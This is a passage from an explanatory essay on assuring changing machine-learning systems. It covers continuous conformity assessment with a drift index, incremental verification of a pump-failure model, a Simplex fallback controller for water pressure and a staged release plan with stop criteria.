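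The approach is now a technical specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from a European standards body. One of its worked examples concerns a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. Every day, and whenever a new version goes into service, software calculates the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of drift. If pᵢ is the share of training data in band i and qᵢ the share of current data in that band,

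PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

In the example, the index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The system's status changes to temporarily non-conformant, and the report gives the owner about a week to retrain the model on recent data. The next round of measurements shows whether the retraining worked. The specification also allows companies to assess themselves this way, without an outside auditor or a certificate.

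ETSI's two worked examples are about fictitious companies. Knoblauch and Shrestha's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) reports a proof of concept on a real model that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. Knoblauch and Großmann also mention an earlier pilot in cloud security. Such trials can show that the measurements are practical, but finding out whether the certificates prevent accidents would take long use in the field.

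They also do not settle a company's legal position. ETSI acknowledges that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require this method. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that both of the Act's assessment routes assume an assessor can test a system's behaviour at one point in time. The Act allows for changes planned in advance, but the Commission has not yet said whether unpredictable drift within agreed limits counts as planned.

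### Measuring what is convenient

Continuous evidence could easily consist of convenient measurements that miss hazards. Suppose the pump company adopts ETSI's index and limit, and divides vibration readings into low, medium and high. The shares were 60%, 30% and 10% in the training data, but are 40%, 35% and 25% in a hot summer. The index is then 0.23, which is above the limit, so the system becomes non-conformant even if the model still predicts failures correctly. When the contractor fits new bearings that produce the same readings as the old ones, the index is zero and the certificate remains valid, even though the model misses 70% of failures on those pumps.

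The index is attractive because it needs no labels, but a year of daily results near zero might make managers overconfident.

Defenders of continuous assurance can reply that the company should start with the claims in its assurance case and choose measurements that could disprove them. Herd and Heinemann follow UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that distinguishes safety performance indicators from ordinary performance figures. Each safety indicator is tied to a claim, and the claim is false if the indicator crosses its threshold. For the pump model, these would include the number of breakdowns without an alarm, counted separately for each type of bearing, the share of flagged pumps that crews reach in time, and the number of floods.

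Some of these indicators give early warning and others record harm that has already happened. The company needs both, because serious harm is rare. If the true average is one flood a month, about one month in twelve will have three or more by chance, so detecting a moderate increase from floods alone would take a long time.

ETSI also requires companies to trace each result back to a risk and a requirement, which gives an auditor grounds to reject measurements chosen only for convenience. This only partly answers the objection, because the index in ETSI's example traces back to a recognised risk, drift, and would still miss the new bearings. A better check is to replay the readings and breakdowns from an earlier change of bearings and see whether the proposed indicator would have crossed its threshold. If not, the company should not use it as evidence for the claim, even if its link to the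 risk is well documented.

### Reusing a proof after a small change

Formal verification can prove that a network has a property for every input in a chosen range, whereas measurements can cover only the readings that have occurred. For the pump model, the property might be that the score is at least 0.5, which raises an alarm, whenever vibration is between 8 and 12 mm/s. Repeating the proof for each version can take a lot of computing time, so incremental verification tries to reuse the earlier proof.

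Suppose the proof for version 37 showed that its score never falls below 0.62 in this range. The company then retrains only the network's last layer, which multiplies 20 internal signals by weights and adds them up, together with a constant. Each signal is between 0 and 1. If no weight changes by more than 0.003 and the constant changes by no more than 0.01, the score can change by at most

20 × 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.07.

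The score of version 38 therefore cannot fall below 0.55, so the company knows that the property still holds without running a new search. If the score could have changed by 0.15, the guaranteed minimum would have been only 0.47. Version 38 might still have the property, but the company would have to verify it in another way.

A verifier can also reuse the structure of an earlier proof. It often divides a range of inputs into smaller pieces until it can prove the property for each one. For the next version of the model, it can start with the same pieces and subdivide only those where the proof fails.

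The work saved by reusing an old proof depends on how similar the two versions of the model are. Retraining from scratch can change every weight even if the predictions stay almost the same, so little of the old proof may be useful. Zheng and colleagues add that formal verification is hard to apply to large networks and that it is hard to specify what an open-ended learned component should do.

The company can only prove properties that it can express in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. It cannot prove that every failing pump triggers an alarm by analysing the network alone, because that also depends on how pumps fail. If new bearings fail at 4 mm/s, the proof for readings between 8 and 12 mm/s remains correct but does not cover the pumps now at risk.

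### A safe controller behind the learned one

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about a learned model that controls a machine. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor predicts whether the machine could soon reach an unsafe state. If it could, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Zheng and colleagues use this arrangement as the runtime layer of their proposed framework.

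Suppose the pressure in a water main must stay below 10 bar. A learned controller sets the pump's speed, and the fallback is to stop the pump. The monitor must act while there is still time for the fallback to work, so it switches at

10 − e − r(T + D).

Here e is the largest possible sensor error, r is the fastest rate at which pressure can rise, T is the time between checks and D is the time the fallback needs to stop the rise. With an error of 0.1 bar, a rise of 0.2 bar a second, a check every second and a delay of three seconds, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 9.1 bar.

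The calculation allows for the worst command that any version of the learned controller could give, and it does not use the controller's weights, training data or accuracy. The safety claim therefore holds for all 120 versions, as long as the four numbers are right. A poisoned version, or one ruined by model collapse, would run the pump badly but could not push the pressure above the limit.

Each part of the arrangement has its own requirements:

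- **The monitor** has to read the pressure within the stated error and run on time. If the pressure sensor drifts by 1 bar, the monitor will act too late. It should not depend on the learned component or on a sensor that an attacker could falsify.
- **The physical model** has to include the fastest possible rise. If the contractor fits a larger impeller that can raise the pressure by 0.3 bar a second, the switching point has to fall to 8.7 bar. With the old setting, the pressure could reach 10.4.
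- **The fallback** has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch. Stopping the pump does not help if a closing valve elsewhere is causing the rise.

Runtime protection can make a system less available. If the pressure normally exceeds 9.1 bar for an hour every morning, the fallback will stop the pump every morning. Even if it prevents every burst pipe, a system that stops the water ten times a day is safe only in a narrow sense. A learned controller may cause more stops as it gets worse, so the company should monitor how often the fallback takes over.

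Neural Simplex, a variant of the architecture, also retrains the learned controller after the safe one takes over, so that it can resume control and need fewer interventions. The safety claim does not depend on this retraining succeeding. Data from these periods need a label because the safe controller, rather than the learned one, produced the pump's behaviour.

Some systems have no state that is safe for everyone. Stopping a pump may prevent a burst but cut off a hospital's water, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. In the nuclear-store scenario of Abeywickrama and colleagues, the robot slows down when radiation exceeds one limit and halts when it exceeds a higher one. The robot then waits in a place with high radiation for someone to retrieve it, so halting ends the mission safely only if there is a safe way to retrieve the robot.

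The approach is also of little use for the model that predicts pump failures. A monitor can measure pressure, but it cannot detect that the model has missed a failing bearing. The closest fallback would be to inspect every pump by hand. At one hour per pump, a monthly inspection of the fleet would take 10,000 hours.

### Releasing a version to 10,000 pumps

The failure-prediction model therefore needs protection from the release process itself. Before the process starts, the company checks the origin of the new training data and inspects a sample of pumps for tampering. It also decides what results would stop the release, so that nobody has to set the limits under pressure to finish. It could then proceed as follows:

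| Step | Time | What the company checks | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | 1 week | Failures caught for each type of bearing | Less than 75% for any type, or clearly worse than an earlier approved version |
| Trial alongside the old version | 4 weeks | Number of alarms, and pumps on which the versions disagree | More alarms than crews can handle, or new misses where a failure would be dangerous |
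| Release to 100 pumps | 1 week | Installation, memory and battery use | Sensors that stop reporting |
| Release to 1,000 pumps | 4 weeks | Breakdowns without an alarm | Eight or more missed failures |
| Release to all pumps | Until the next version | The safety indicators in the assurance case | Return to the old version if an indicator crosses its limit |

The trial runs in shadow mode, so only the old version sends out crews. The company can count the new version's alarms before anyone has to respond to them, which tests the assurance case's assumption about crews. If only the new version flags a pump in an empty field, the company can wait to see whether the pump fails. If the pump is beneath a hospital, the company should send a crew at once to inspect the bearing.

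The first 100 pumps will have only about two failures a month, so a week of testing on them can reveal technical faults but almost nothing about missed failures. A thousand pumps should have about 20 failures a month, and the release stops if the new version misses eight or more of the 20. A version that catches 80% of failures has a 3% chance of being stopped by mistake. The chance of stopping rises to 23% for a version that catches 70% and 87% for one that catches 50%. This step therefore guards against a serious decline, while the acceptance test and later monitoring are needed to detect smaller ones.

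The thousand pumps should come from different sites and include both types of bearing. Even so, 200 pumps with new bearings would have only about two failures in the month, which is too few to judge that group from the staged release. The company has to rely on inspections and on tests with all its confirmed failures instead.

The whole process takes ten weeks, so the company could not complete it for every monthly version before the next one was ready. It could keep training monthly but release a version each quarter, and have crews inspect the affected pumps by hand after a change of bearings. For a planned change, the company could shorten the process by collecting data from the new bearings before the contractor fits them across the fleet.

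Going back to the old version should be faster than releasing the new one. If each sensor has room for two 32 kB models, it can keep the old one and switch back to it after a short signed command. Some sensors will be offline when the company sends the command, so every sensor should report which version it is running, and crews should treat pumps that have not confirmed the change as unmonitored. The company must also reopen the assurance case, because the pumps may have changed since the old version was tested.
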